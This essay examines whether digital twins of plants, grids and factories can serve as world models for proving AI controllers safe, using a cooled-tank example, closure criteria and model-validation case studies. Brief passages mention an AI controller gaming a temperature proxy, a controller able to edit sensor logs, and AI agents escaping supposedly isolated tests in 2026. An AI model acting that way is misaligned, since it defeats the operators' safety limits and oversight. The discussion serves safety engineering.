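# Digital twins of industrial facilities as models for proving AI controllers safe

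## Digital twins and the safety proof they would support

A digital twin is a computer model of one physical system, such as a refinery, a power grid or a jet engine. It takes in live data from the system and helps people or software decide how to run it. Engineers use twins to schedule maintenance, test changes before making them and sometimes control equipment directly. In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed an approach to AI safety in which developers prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, and for most surroundings nobody has a good one. An industrial facility with walls, metered inputs and many sensors may be an exception, because its operators may already have a digital twin of it.

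### What a digital twin is

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), from the US National Academies, defines a digital twin as a set of "virtual information constructs" that imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system. The twin is updated over time with data from the physical system, can predict, and informs decisions that have value. The committee took most of this from a 2020 definition by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. It added the requirement of prediction because a twin has to make predictions beyond the data already collected. It also added a sentence that makes two-way interaction between the twin and the physical system central. Sensor readings, inspection results and logs correct the model's parameters and its estimates of quantities that no sensor measures directly. The model's output, in turn, leads to changes in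 the physical system, such as a new valve setting or an earlier maintenance date. Either a person or software acting alone may make these changes.

Michael Grieves, who worked on product life-cycle management (keeping the information about a product together from design to disposal), presented the idea of a digital twin in 2002, before it had that name. He showed an industry audience a slide with a real space, a virtual space and a link in each direction. Grieves and Vickers (2017), in *Digital Twin*, dated the slide to a University of Michigan meeting in December 2002, but Grieves (2019), in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems*, moved the date to October after he found an earlier talk of his. He first called the scheme the Mirrored Spaces Model and credits the present name to John Vickers of the US space agency NASA. According to a NASA chronology, the term appeared in the agency's 2010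 roadmap for materials and manufacturing.

*The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles* (Glaessgen and Stargel, 2012) proposed combining very detailed simulation with on-board health monitoring, maintenance history and fleet data. Glaessgen and Stargel wanted this because existing certification assumed that test conditions were similar to flight conditions, and they expected that assumption to become less reliable for lighter vehicles under heavier loads.

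The term "digital twin" is still used loosely. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, introduces a twin as an electronic representation of a real-world entity, which would cover many ordinary models. Wright and Davidson, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, complained of this blurring in *How To Tell The Difference Between A Model and A Digital Twin* (2020). They define a twin as a model of an object, an evolving set of data about that object, and a means of adjusting the model to the data. Their definition requires the object to exist, whereas Grieves and Vickers allow a twin of a product that nobody has built yet. For a safety claim about a running plant, the stricter definition is more useful.

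A digital twin of a heat exchanger models one installed unit, including the fouling it has built up since the spring, and the twin's parameters change as the unit does. An ordinary simulation models only the design and stays the same unless a programmer edits it. Wright and Davidson therefore think a twin is worth having only when the object changes over time and measurements can capture the change.

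The discussion below relies on three terms from simulation practice, as the National Academies define them. Verification determines whether a program correctly solves the mathematical model's equations. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification estimates how uncertain the model's calculations of real quantities are, with the aim of accounting for every source of uncertainty. The team that builds a conventional simulation can often do this work before release and then largely leave it alone. But a digital twin's physical counterpart ages, technicians replace its sensors, and managers use the model to answer new questions. The National Academies committee concluded that all three activities must be continual for a twin, and that there is a gap between the problems older methods addressed and those twins will raise.

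### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) starts from a concern much like Glaessgen and Stargel's, that tests support a safety claim only while the conditions of use resemble those of the test. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, that is evidence about the next million, unless human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Testers can also miss failures.

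Their alternative has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If no proof is available, the verifier may instead supply an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Nobody has to understand how the AI system arrives at its outputs, as long as the verifier can establish that they are acceptable. The proposal also includes monitoring during operation for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state, because switching the AI system off isn't always safe, as with the controller of a moving car.

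The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate them. An over-approximating model allows everything the real system can do, and possibly some things it can't. The extra behavior can reduce performance, because the verifier may reject a safe controller, but omitting behavior the real system is capable of compromises safety, because the verifier may approve an unsafe one.

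The words "relevant to the specification" make the demand achievable. Grieves and Vickers describe an ideal twin that would hold any information an inspection of the physical product could yield, from the atomic scale up. A safety proof doesn't need that much detail and would probably be harder to produce with it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a more abstract model can make verification more tractable, though it may be less accurate. The model must still include everything that could break the specification.

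They hope such methods could secure infrastructure such as power grids, nuclear plants and water supply. They also point out that engineers already write adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, as they do for aircraft controllers. A well-instrumented industrial plant looks like another such environment.

### A cooled tank

Take a tank of liquid in a chemical plant, with a cooling valve that an AI controller operates. Let x be the number of degrees Celsius by which the tank is above its set temperature. Each minute, x changes to a new value:

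new x = 0.9x − 0.5u + w

Here u is the command to the cooling valve, and w is everything the twin leaves out, such as an unusually warm delivery of feedstock or scale on the cooling coil. With no command and no disturbance, the deviation shrinks by a tenth every minute. Each unit of command lowers the temperature by half a degree. The tank must stay within 5 °C of its set temperature, so x must stay between −5 and 5.

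That requirement is the safety specification. The equation is most of the world model, but someone must also state which values w can take. Suppose x is 5 and the controller sends u = 0, so the next value is 4.5 + w. If w never exceeds 0.5, the tank stays within its limit. If w can reach 0.6, the tank can reach 5.1 °C and the specification fails, even though the equation is the same.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. With Bayesian uncertainty, the model assigns probabilities to the values of the disturbance w, for example using a bell curve with a stated spread. With Knightian uncertainty, it gives only a range for w, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every value in that range. If the real disturbances never pass 0.3 in either direction, a range from −0.5 to 0.5 is a conservative over-approximation.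 Similarly, a model can allow for an operator opening a hatch or leaving it closed, and require safety in both cases, without predicting which will happen.

Even the tank example shows why it is hard to prove things about a model that changes. If new sensor data moves the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.93, the next value after 5 with no command is 4.65 + w, and the room for w shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35. A controller that passed with the old coefficient may fail with the new one. After every such update, whether it corrects an old mistake or follows drift in the plant, the existing proof applies only to the old model.

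### Six levels of world model

How much a safety proof is worth depends on the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would bring if built successfully. The scale covers world models in general, and a digital twin's level depends on how its makers built and checked it.

| Level | World model | Twin that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system's design | None |
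| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network trained on the plant's records |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against specific human-made models | A learned twin that proposes explicit equations for the plant |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A physics-based twin whose structure and coefficients engineers have checked |
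| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A physics-based twin with such a proof |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | None |

The neural-network twin is easy to place at level 1, but the physics-based twin is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built engineering models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high by their own definitions. Level 5 has no world model. Level 4 requires a formal proof that links the model to fundamental physics, and a twin with a heat-transfer coefficient fitted to last month's temperatures normally has no such proof. Level 3 fits it better, provided that experts have audited all of it. Even a twin with perfect physics would need data, because Dalrymple and colleagues concede that initial and boundary conditions have to come from observation. For a plant, these include how dirty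 the coil is today.

Parts of the same twin can also be at different levels. For example, the equations for pumps and pipes might reach level 3 while the part that forecasts customer demand is a black box at level 1.

The scale does not measure accuracy. A neural network may well forecast tomorrow's tank temperature better than the one-line equation. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned world models are good at anticipating likely states but often lack the operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty and causal dependencies that a safety claim needs.

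Suppose the plant's old controller opened the valve whenever the tank grew warm, so the records show an open valve together with a warm tank. A network trained on those records can forecast well as long as the old controller is running and still be wrong about the valve's effect. Once a new AI controller opens the valve at other times, accurate forecasts depend on getting that effect right. In the equation, the effect is the term −0.5u, which an engineer can read, dispute and test by moving the valve.

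### From the model to the plant

A verifier proves that if the tank follows the equation and w stays between −0.5 and 0.5, then this controller keeps x between −5 and 5. Whether the tank and w meet those conditions can't be settled by mathematics. That is a claim about steel, liquid and the weather, and somebody has to support it with measurements and physical argument. The relation that lets the proved property carry over to the real tank is usually called conformance. In one form of conformance, the model's permitted behaviours include every behaviour of the real tank.

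This gap can be easy to miss because "verification" refers to two different checks. A software team can verify that the twin's code computes 0.9x − 0.5u + w correctly, and a verifier in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues can prove the controller safe against that equation. Even if both checks are done correctly, the tank can still overheat if scale on the coil has cut the valve's effect from 0.5 to 0.3. Only validation and uncertainty quantification address how well the equation matches the real tank.

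Dalrymple and colleagues offer a very simple way to relate a proof about the model to reality. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and a proof covers n steps, the specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute for the tank, the guarantee is about 99.86 per cent over a day of 1,440 minutes, but only about 59 per cent over a year. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong prediction need not lead to an overheated tank, but the proof does not justify claiming a higher figure.

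The value of ε has to come from outside the proof. If the only evidence were a count of minutes in which the model had held, and the minutes were independent, an operator would need about three million of them without an error to support an ε of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence. That is nearly six years, during which the plant would have to stay the same. Counting alone would therefore leave the safety case dependent on the testing that the proposal was meant to avoid. A physical limit on w, such as the greatest heat that the feed pipe can deliver in a minute, is much stronger evidence.

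Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The answer is fair, but too much uncertainty makes a proof impossible. If the most anyone could claim about the tank were that w lies between −6 and 6, the possible temperatures after any command would span 12 degrees. The permitted band is 10 degrees wide, so no controller could be proved safe. A proof is possible only where w is small and somebody can show why. Insulated walls, a metered feed and a locked door all help keep w small, but an open environment has few such features.

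## Stating the safety claim and how closed the facility is

A verifier needs a precise safety claim as well as a range for w. A provable claim names the hazard, a variable with a limit, a time horizon, the allowed starting states, and an upper bound on what can enter across the site boundary. "The tank won't overheat" can't be proved as written because it doesn't specify a temperature, a period or conditions.

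### From a hazard to a number

Safety engineers usually start from the harm and work back to a variable. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) first identifies the losses, the hazards, and the boundary between the system and its environment, then models the controls. Losses include deaths, property damage and pollution. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions.

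Proving that a tank will not release toxic material requires a much smaller world model than proving that no release will kill anyone. Whether the tank releases anything depends mostly on the tank itself, while deaths also depend on the wind and on who is nearby, neither of which the plant's operator controls. The claim about releases is also more cautious, because any release violates it, even if nobody is downwind.

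An exercise in Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* uses a reactor much like the cooled tank. A toxic catalyst flows in, the reaction produces heat and pressure, and water and a condenser cool it. The losses are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. The hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. For the tank, suppose the liquid gives off toxic gas when it is more than 5 °C above its set temperature, and solidifies and blocks the outlet when it is more than 5 °C below. The variable is then the temperature deviation x, which must stay between −5 and 5 °C.

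US law already requires many chemical companies to record such limits. Under the federal process-safety rule, a plant's records must include safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. They must also include an evaluation of the consequences of going outside those limits. In its guidance, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, expects a qualitative estimate of these consequences. A plant that complies therefore has the numerical limits for a specification, but its records may not include a time horizon or a bound on disturbances.

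Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine when designing automated controllers. They also warn that a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI system optimises against the proxy. Temperature is one such proxy. A controller trained to maximise output could keep the measured temperature inside the band while pressure climbs, or while a hot spot forms in a part of the tank that the thermometer doesn't reach. Checking that no other variable belongs in the specification takes much longer than writing "x stays between −5 and 5".

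### The claim for the tank

Let the valve command u run from 0 (shut) to 10 (fully open). The claim could then read:

> If the tank starts within 2 °C of its set temperature, and w stays between −0.5 and 0.5, then under this controller x stays between −5 and 5 at every one-minute step for the next 24 hours.

In symbols, the safety claim is that the controller's commands keep −5 ≤ xₜ ≤ 5 for t = 1, …, 1,440, for every starting value x₀ in [−2, 2] and every sequence w₁, …, w₁₄₄₀ in [−0.5, 0.5]. A test tries only some combinations of starting value and sequence.

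Changing any of the numbers can change whether the claim is true. Suppose that w can reach 0.6, the valve stays shut and the tank starts at its set temperature. The largest possible deviation after t minutes is 6 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ). This is 4.999 after 17 minutes and 5.10 after 18, so the claim holds over a period of 15 minutes but not over a day. If the tank starts with a deviation of 5 instead, it can break the limit in the first minute.

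If w stays within its original range, keeping the valve shut satisfies the claim indefinitely, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 is exactly 5. The AI controller opens the valve because the product may need a steadier temperature than safety requires, but this adds the danger of overcooling. One minute at full command can take the tank from the set temperature to −5.5. Thomas's other hazard, the inability to make the product, needs a separate claim, because a controller that never acts can still satisfy the safety claim.

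STPA includes a check that helps to find gaps in the equation. For each command, analysts ask whether a hazard follows if the controller fails to send it, sends it, sends it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon. The tank equation handles missing and unwanted cooling, but it cannot represent a late command because it assumes that the valve responds within the same minute. If the valve takes a minute longer, the new temperature depends on the previous command, and a proof about the original equation no longer applies. The safety claim is about the liquid's temperature, but the controller receives only a thermometer reading. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.2 °C, a reading of 4.8 °C may mean that the tank is already at its limit.

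The range for w also needs a justification, and it helps to divide the range by source. Suppose the feed can add at most 0.3 °C in a minute, heat through the walls 0.1, and everything else 0.1. Each figure should have a physical reason, such as a narrow feed pipe and a switch that rejects warm deliveries. If a contractor runs a steam hose past the tank and adds another 0.1, the total rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and with the valve shut the tank may have only those 17 minutes.

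The proof would still be correct, but one of its conditions would have failed, and a backup would have to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose backup has a smaller specification to maintain and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

### Whether closure makes a model trustworthy

A good fence and enough meters do not necessarily let engineers verify a model of a site. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establish that the model is true, which they held is possible only in a closed system, and natural systems are never closed. They were writing about groundwater and geochemistry, and their examples included the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain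 in Nevada.

They illustrate the point with the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home, so the statement looks false. The visitor later learns that the writer left because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete because it didn't allow for extraordinary circumstances. The tank equation also leaves out a condition, that nothing else happens to the tank.

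Oreskes and colleagues define a closed system more by what is known about it than by whether it is physically sealed. Verification requires independent evidence that every component is correct, and only formal structures such as proofs in logic and mathematics clearly qualify. Models of physical things fall short because modellers know the input parameters incompletely, equations average away detail below some scale, people take measurements at a different scale from the model's, and those measurements depend on assumptions about instruments. Even a locked steel tank has all of these problems and is therefore an open system by this standard: its heat-transfer coefficient is an estimate, the temperature x is a single number although the liquid is warmer in some places than in others, and the thermometer samples a single point.

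Agreement with data doesn't prove the twin correct either, because different models can produce the same output and errors can cancel. Suppose the tank's old controller always sent u = 0.2x to open the valve when the tank grew warm. The twin's equation then predicts a next value of 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x, apart from disturbances. A model with 0.86 in place of 0.9, and a valve effect of 0.3 in place of 0.5, also predicts 0.8x. Years of warm-tank records from that controller could not distinguish the two models, although they differ in how strongly the valve cools the tank.

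A plant operator can settle this by experiment, which a hydrologist often can't do. Oreskes and colleagues point out that sampling the ground thoroughly enough would take so many drill holes that the drilling might change how water flows through it. The tank's operator can send u = 4 for one minute, see whether the valve removes 2 °C or 1.2 °C, and repeat the test until the disturbances no longer hide the difference. Being able to run such tests is a better reason to trust a facility's model than the fence around the facility.

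Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models' predictions against what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or failed to anticipate a later change. Five hydrological studies are weak evidence about a 24-hour prediction for an instrumented tank, but both causes can occur in a plant. For example, the model may omit a pipe or the plant may switch to a new feedstock supplier, and widening the error bars on known coefficients doesn't protect against either problem.

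They would let modellers speak only of confirmation, which comes in degrees. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares their worry about overconfidence but thinks that even "confirming the model" is the wrong aim, since modellers usually already know that some of its assumptions are false. She thinks modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose. In her stronger sense, a model is adequate if the purpose is very likely to be achieved whenever a certain kind of user applies the model in a certain way and in certain circumstances. One of her examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters use to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours. The circumstances include a climate like today's and no power cuts to the forecasters' computers.

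Parker's account suits safety proofs because a deliberately conservative twin may forecast poorly and still be adequate for showing that the tank can't overheat. Success at one job, such as scheduling coil cleaning, doesn't make a twin adequate for another. But "very likely" is a weaker standard than proof, and Parker leaves the required likelihood open because it depends on what is at stake.

### Fitting the plant to the model

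Much of a facility also differs from groundwater in that people designed it. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguishes how scientists and engineers use models. A scientist builds a model to match something that already exists, while an engineer often models something that hasn't been built yet and then has to make it match the model. For example, if a chip adds incorrectly, its maker discards the chip and doesn't change the model of arithmetic.

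Lee accepts that any definite statement about a system's safety is really a statement about a model, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. He is more optimistic than Oreskes and colleagues about what engineers can do with such statements. Silicon has thermal noise and crystal defects, yet chips perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years without an error. A chip can still stop matching its logical model if it gets too hot, is mechanically damaged, loses power or has a bit flipped by a stray particle. Engineers therefore add margins. For a feedback controller, Lee wants a proof that the model stays stable under reasonable variations in its parameters, as well as at their nominal values.

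A digital twin looks more like Lee's scientific model, because its makers adjust it to match the plant. *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning* (Wagg, Burr and colleagues, 2025) describes typical model-making as a loop that starts with observations of a physical system and ends with improvements to the model, though it notes that in design work the system may not exist yet. But *Models in Engineering Design as Decision-Making Aids* (Eckert and Hillerbrand) concludes that many apparent differences between scientific and engineering models are a matter of degree.

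For a working plant, it is best to decide separately for each coefficient whether to change the model to match the plant or maintain the plant to match the model. Suppose the twin's estimate of the valve's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Engineers can change the model and prove the controller safe again, or they can clean the coil. If the original proof covered every value from 0.4 to 0.6, they can keep the proof and clean the coil before the estimate reaches 0.4. The plant then has to match the model, as a chip has to match its design, and engineers use the twin's estimate to check that it does. This works for a dirty coil or a sticking valve. It can't work for the weather, and it works badly for anything that crews can't reach or the twin can't detect.

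Chemical plants have procedures for keeping equipment as designed. OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000) lists the elements of the US rule, which include mechanical integrity, management of change, contractors and a safety review before start-up. But having procedures doesn't guarantee the state of the equipment. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, notes that the explosion at the Texas City refinery involved a blowout drum (a vessel that receives emergency discharges) that was too small, as well as alarms and level sensors that didn't work. A good model could have exposed the undersized drum. The failed sensors are a worse problem for a twin, because they would have cut off the data meant to keep it accurate.

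### Five kinds of closure

"Closed" can refer to at least five properties of a facility:

- few materials and forms of energy enter unmeasured;
- people, including maintenance crews, can't change conditions without a record;
- the installed equipment matches the configuration in the model;
- the controller can act only through outputs that the model includes;
- the physics inside the site holds no surprises.

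A fence helps mainly with the first two. The table grades five types of facility on each. The grades are comparative judgements about a typical, well-run site, and a particular site could differ by a grade or more.

| Facility | Materials and energy | People and maintenance | Equipment configuration | Controller outputs | Internal physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Medium: weather and computing load vary, but equipment ratings cap the servers' heat | Medium: few people, frequent work on servers | Medium: new racks change the airflow | High: fans, pumps and chillers, if the controller has no other network access | High: air and water at mild temperatures, with slow fouling |
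| Chemical plant | Medium: meters on the feeds, but composition varies | Low: contractors and repairs often alter conditions | Medium: formal review of changes, but also temporary fixes | Medium: known limits on each valve, but some valves connect whole units | Low: corrosion, fouling and unintended reactions |
| Nuclear plant | High: the same fuel between refuellings, though cooling water and backup grid power come from outside | High: guarded access and written procedures, with more workers during shutdowns | High: formal review of each change | High: limited actuators and independent shutdown systems | Medium: well-studied ageing, partly in places that are hard to inspect |
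| Robot cell | High: electricity and parts of known shape | Medium: opening the gate stops the robot, but people enter to clear jams | Medium: new tools and programs for new products | High: motor ratings and hard stops limit movement | High: wear that is easy to test for |
| Power grid | Low: weather and millions of users | Low: repair crews, the public and other companies | Low: switching and new generators keep changing the network | Medium: known commands with distant effects | Medium: good circuit theory, but ageing lines and proprietary software in solar and battery converters |

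An input can be unpredictable and still have a limit. Nobody knows what computing work a data centre's customers will send, but the installed servers can't turn more electricity into heat than their power supplies can draw. A worst-case claim needs only that limit. The power grid has few comparable limits, because demand, sunshine and storms affect it at millions of points.

People are harder to model than heat, but equipment can simplify the problem. In a robot cell, a switch on the gate cuts power to the arm whenever someone opens the gate. The world model then doesn't have to explain why a technician came in, as long as the switch works and the arm stops before the technician can reach it. A chemical plant has no equivalent safeguard for a contractor who leaves a bypass valve open.

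Limits on the controller's outputs can be physical too. A mechanical stop that limits the tank's valve to u = 9 would keep x at or above −5 for one minute from the set temperature, whatever the software sent. After a second such minute x could reach −9.5, so the stop only delays the drop and the controller still needs a proof. The stop also limits only the valve. Software that can message operators, edit the sensor log or order feedstock can affect the tank in ways the equation omits. A model of valve commands therefore covers only a controller that can do nothing else. Such isolation can fail, as it did in 2026 when AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached outside systems.

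Closing the site does not prevent corrosion, scale or fatigue, because they develop inside it. Suppose that scale weakens the tank's cooling valve by 1 per cent a week. Even if the site were sealed and perfectly metered, the valve's effect would still fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in about 51 weeks. Over the 24 hours of the claim, it would fall by only about 0.14 per cent, which a small tolerance can absorb. A short horizon that operators renew is therefore a sensible response to slow ageing, but it gives much less protection against a tube that bursts without warning.

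High grades in four columns don't make up for a low one in the fifth, since a single omitted influence can use up the whole range for w. On this basis, the robot cell and the nuclear plant look like the best candidates and the grid looks like the worst. A grid operator could draw the boundary around a single transformer, treat the current through it as a measured input, and use a circuit breaker to enforce the limit. Engineers could then plausibly prove that the transformer won't overheat. But the breaker protects the transformer by disconnecting it. This pushes its load onto neighbouring equipment and can help start a blackout, which the claim wouldn't cover.

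## Choosing a model for a plant, a grid or a factory

Engineers need the current through a transformer, the air temperature and a few properties of its oil and windings to predict whether it will overheat, but they have to model thousands of generators, lines and loads to predict a blackout. The National Academies committee expects the twin of a complex system to be a set of coupled models, and wants their type and detail to suit the decision at hand and the available computing power. If the decision is whether to trust an AI controller, a verifier also has to be able to work with the models' equations.

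### What the equations describe

A model of a process plant is mostly bookkeeping. In each vessel, the mass of a substance changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, plus or minus what reactions produce or consume. An energy balance does the same for heat. For a well-stirred tank it reads:

ρcV dT/dt = ρcq(T_in − T) + heat from reactions − heat removed by cooling

Here T is the temperature of the liquid, T_in the temperature of the feed, V the volume, q the flow through the tank, ρ the density and c the heat capacity. The 0.9 in the equation for the cooled tank can come from the flow term. If fresh liquid at the set temperature replaces about a tenth of the contents each minute, any deviation from that temperature shrinks by about a tenth each minute. The −0.5u comes from the cooling term. Cooling a tonne of water by half a degree per minute means removing heat at about 35 kilowatts.

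The one-line tank equation has no reaction term. Many reactions roughly double in speed for every 10 °C of warming. Suppose a reaction heats the tank by 0.4 °C a minute at the set temperature, and a constant flow of cooling water removes exactly that much. With the control valve shut and no disturbance, the next deviation is then:

0.9x + 0.4(2^(x/10) − 1)

At x = 5 this gives 4.67, while the simpler equation gives 4.5, so the room for disturbances shrinks from 0.5 to 0.33. At x = 40 it gives 42, so the tank keeps getting hotter by itself.

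Grid engineers choose between three levels of detail. Power-flow equations describe a steady state, in which generation matches load and losses at every junction. For a single line with reactance X between voltages V₁ and V₂, the power is V₁V₂ sin δ / X, where δ is the angle by which one voltage wave leads the other. Electromechanical models add the motion of the generators:

M d²δ/dt² = P_mech − P_elec − D dδ/dt

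A generator's rotor speeds up when its turbine supplies more power than the grid draws. Swings of power between regions die away if the damping of the whole system is positive, and grow until something disconnects if it is negative. Electromagnetic-transient models simulate the voltage wave, typically in steps of microseconds, and can include the fast controls inside solar and battery converters. They run slowly, so engineers mostly use them for small parts of a grid.

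All three also have to track reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing any net work. Reactive power largely determines voltage, which falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment supplies it.

A factory usually needs two different models. A discrete-event model steps through a schedule of events, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing, and updates the queues after each one. It can show whether two carts can block each other permanently, but it reduces a robot's movement to a duration, say 12 seconds. For the arm itself, engineers use equations of motion, M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ, which relate the joint angles q to the motor torques τ through inertia, velocity effects and gravity. A claim that the arm stops before a technician can reach it depends on this second model. For example, an arm that moves at 2 metres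 per second, brakes after a delay of 0.1 seconds and then slows by 5 metres per second every second travels another 0.6 metres before it stops.

### Physics-based, learned and hybrid models

All the equations above come from physics, but a twin can also learn its behaviour from records. The difference matters most outside the range of the data. If the reacting tank has always stayed within 5 °C of its set temperature, a straight line fitted to its records would have a slope of about 0.93 and would fit them almost perfectly. At x = 40 the line predicts 37, which means the tank is cooling, when it is actually running away. A neural network trained on the same records might predict almost anything at 40. The reaction equation gets it right because chemists can measure reaction rates in a laboratory at temperatures nobody would take the plant to.

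Physics helps only if the modeller included the right physics, though. The original tank equation is also a physical one, and it predicts 36.

Learned models are usually faster to run. Training takes a long time, but a trained network can produce a prediction in milliseconds where a detailed simulation takes hours, so engineers often use one in place of the simulation. However, a model that runs quickly can still be slow to verify. With the tank equation, a verifier can find the highest possible next temperature by checking the ends of the ranges for x, u and w. For a neural network, a common method passes a whole set of inputs through the network and calculates a set that contains every possible output. Naeem and Seceleanu (2025) point out in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins* that this set may be too rough to give a definite answer. Large physics-based models can also be too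 hard to verify, particularly if they contain many exponentials and switches.

A hybrid model keeps the physical equation and adds a learned correction r:

new x = 0.9x − 0.5u + r(x, u) + w

If the software clips the network's correction r to between −0.2 and 0.2, the verifier can treat r as another disturbance and ignore the network's internals. This makes a proof possible but doesn't increase the safety margin. With the valve shut at x = 5, r and w together must not exceed 0.5, so the remaining disturbance w can be at most 0.3. The correction improves the forecast, but the proof benefits only if the verifier can also establish more about r than its range.

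### Testing a learned boiler twin against rules

Naeem and Seceleanu tried a less demanding check on a neural-network twin. Their twin represents a wood-fired burner, a fuel store and a boiler, and predicts temperatures, the amounts of wood and water, alarms and fuel requests. They treated the network as a black box and wrote 14 contracts for it, each with an assumption about the situation and a guarantee about the output. For example, if the water is above the minimum level, the twin must predict neither a water alarm nor a signal to turn the burner off. Three contracts require one quantity to follow the trend of another, ten describe how the equipment should function, and one requires the burner to shut down after a critical alarm has lasted five minutes.

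In this procedure, a program first runs the twin on various input scenarios and records its outputs. It smooths the inputs and outputs with a moving average and feeds them into a contract model built from states and clocks. The model checker UPPAAL then searches that model's reachable states for a violation.

The check found three errors. In one scenario, the predicted boiler temperature didn't change while the burner cooled, at times to below the boiling point. In another, noise in the predicted fuel signal caused the twin to request wood when it already had enough. In the third, a noisy water alarm shut down the burner although there was plenty of water. Naeem and Seceleanu say the first error occurred because the network had not learned heat transfer accurately, and they suggest filtering the signals to fix the other two.

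These are useful finds, and the method is fast enough that the researchers propose running it while the plant operates. But UPPAAL's model checking was exhaustive only for the contract model, not for the network. The network was checked only on simulated scenarios, so a clean result would not show how it behaves on other inputs. The check also compares the twin with rules, not with measurements from a boiler, so a twin that is always 20 degrees too warm could satisfy every rule about trends.

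The rules can also be wrong. Under the temperature contract as written, the boiler must not get warmer if the burner is below the boiling point and cooling. But a real boiler can still get warmer while the burner is hotter than the boiler, and an accurate twin would then fail the check. A constant boiler temperature also satisfies the written contract, although Naeem and Seceleanu count it as a violation because they expect the boiler to follow the burner after a delay.

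### A grid model with parts missing

Engineers have to compare a model with real events, preferably failures, to find out whether it resembles the real system. Plant operators rarely publish such comparisons, but grid operators sometimes do, because a blackout can affect millions of people and lead to public inquiries.

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America split into four islands, affecting 7.49 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed the outage in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, while working at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest. A heavily loaded line had sagged close to a tree and shorted. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary power plant began to disconnect because their protection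 malfunctioned. Power started to swing back and forth between regions, and the swings grew. The main alternating-current link to California disconnected 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped.

Kosterev and colleagues then replayed these events in a simulator. They took the starting conditions from control-room data recorded minutes before the collapse, and everything else from the standard database that the region's utilities had assembled for their studies. In the simulation, the swings died away, voltages held up, and the frequency dipped only 60 per cent as far as it had in reality. Accurate data on the grid's present state, one of the main attractions of a digital twin, didn't prevent a badly wrong forecast, because the equations used to predict how that state would change were wrong.

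They needed five changes to match the recordings:

- a detailed model of the direct-current line to Los Angeles, including the controls that had made its power oscillate;
- the automatic control that raised output at three large dams after the McNary generators tripped;
- large steam plants that don't respond at once to falling frequency;
- voltage controls and their limits at plants on the lower Columbia River;
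- motors among the loads, to represent air conditioners and irrigation pumps on a hot Saturday.

With these changes, the simulated damping just before the break-up was −6.35 per cent, against −7.62 per cent in the recordings. Most of the error was therefore in the model's structure. It lacked controls that the real grid had, and adjusting the existing coefficients could not properly have replaced them. The error in the loads was partly structural and partly in the coefficients, because the old model had both the wrong kind of load and the wrong proportions.

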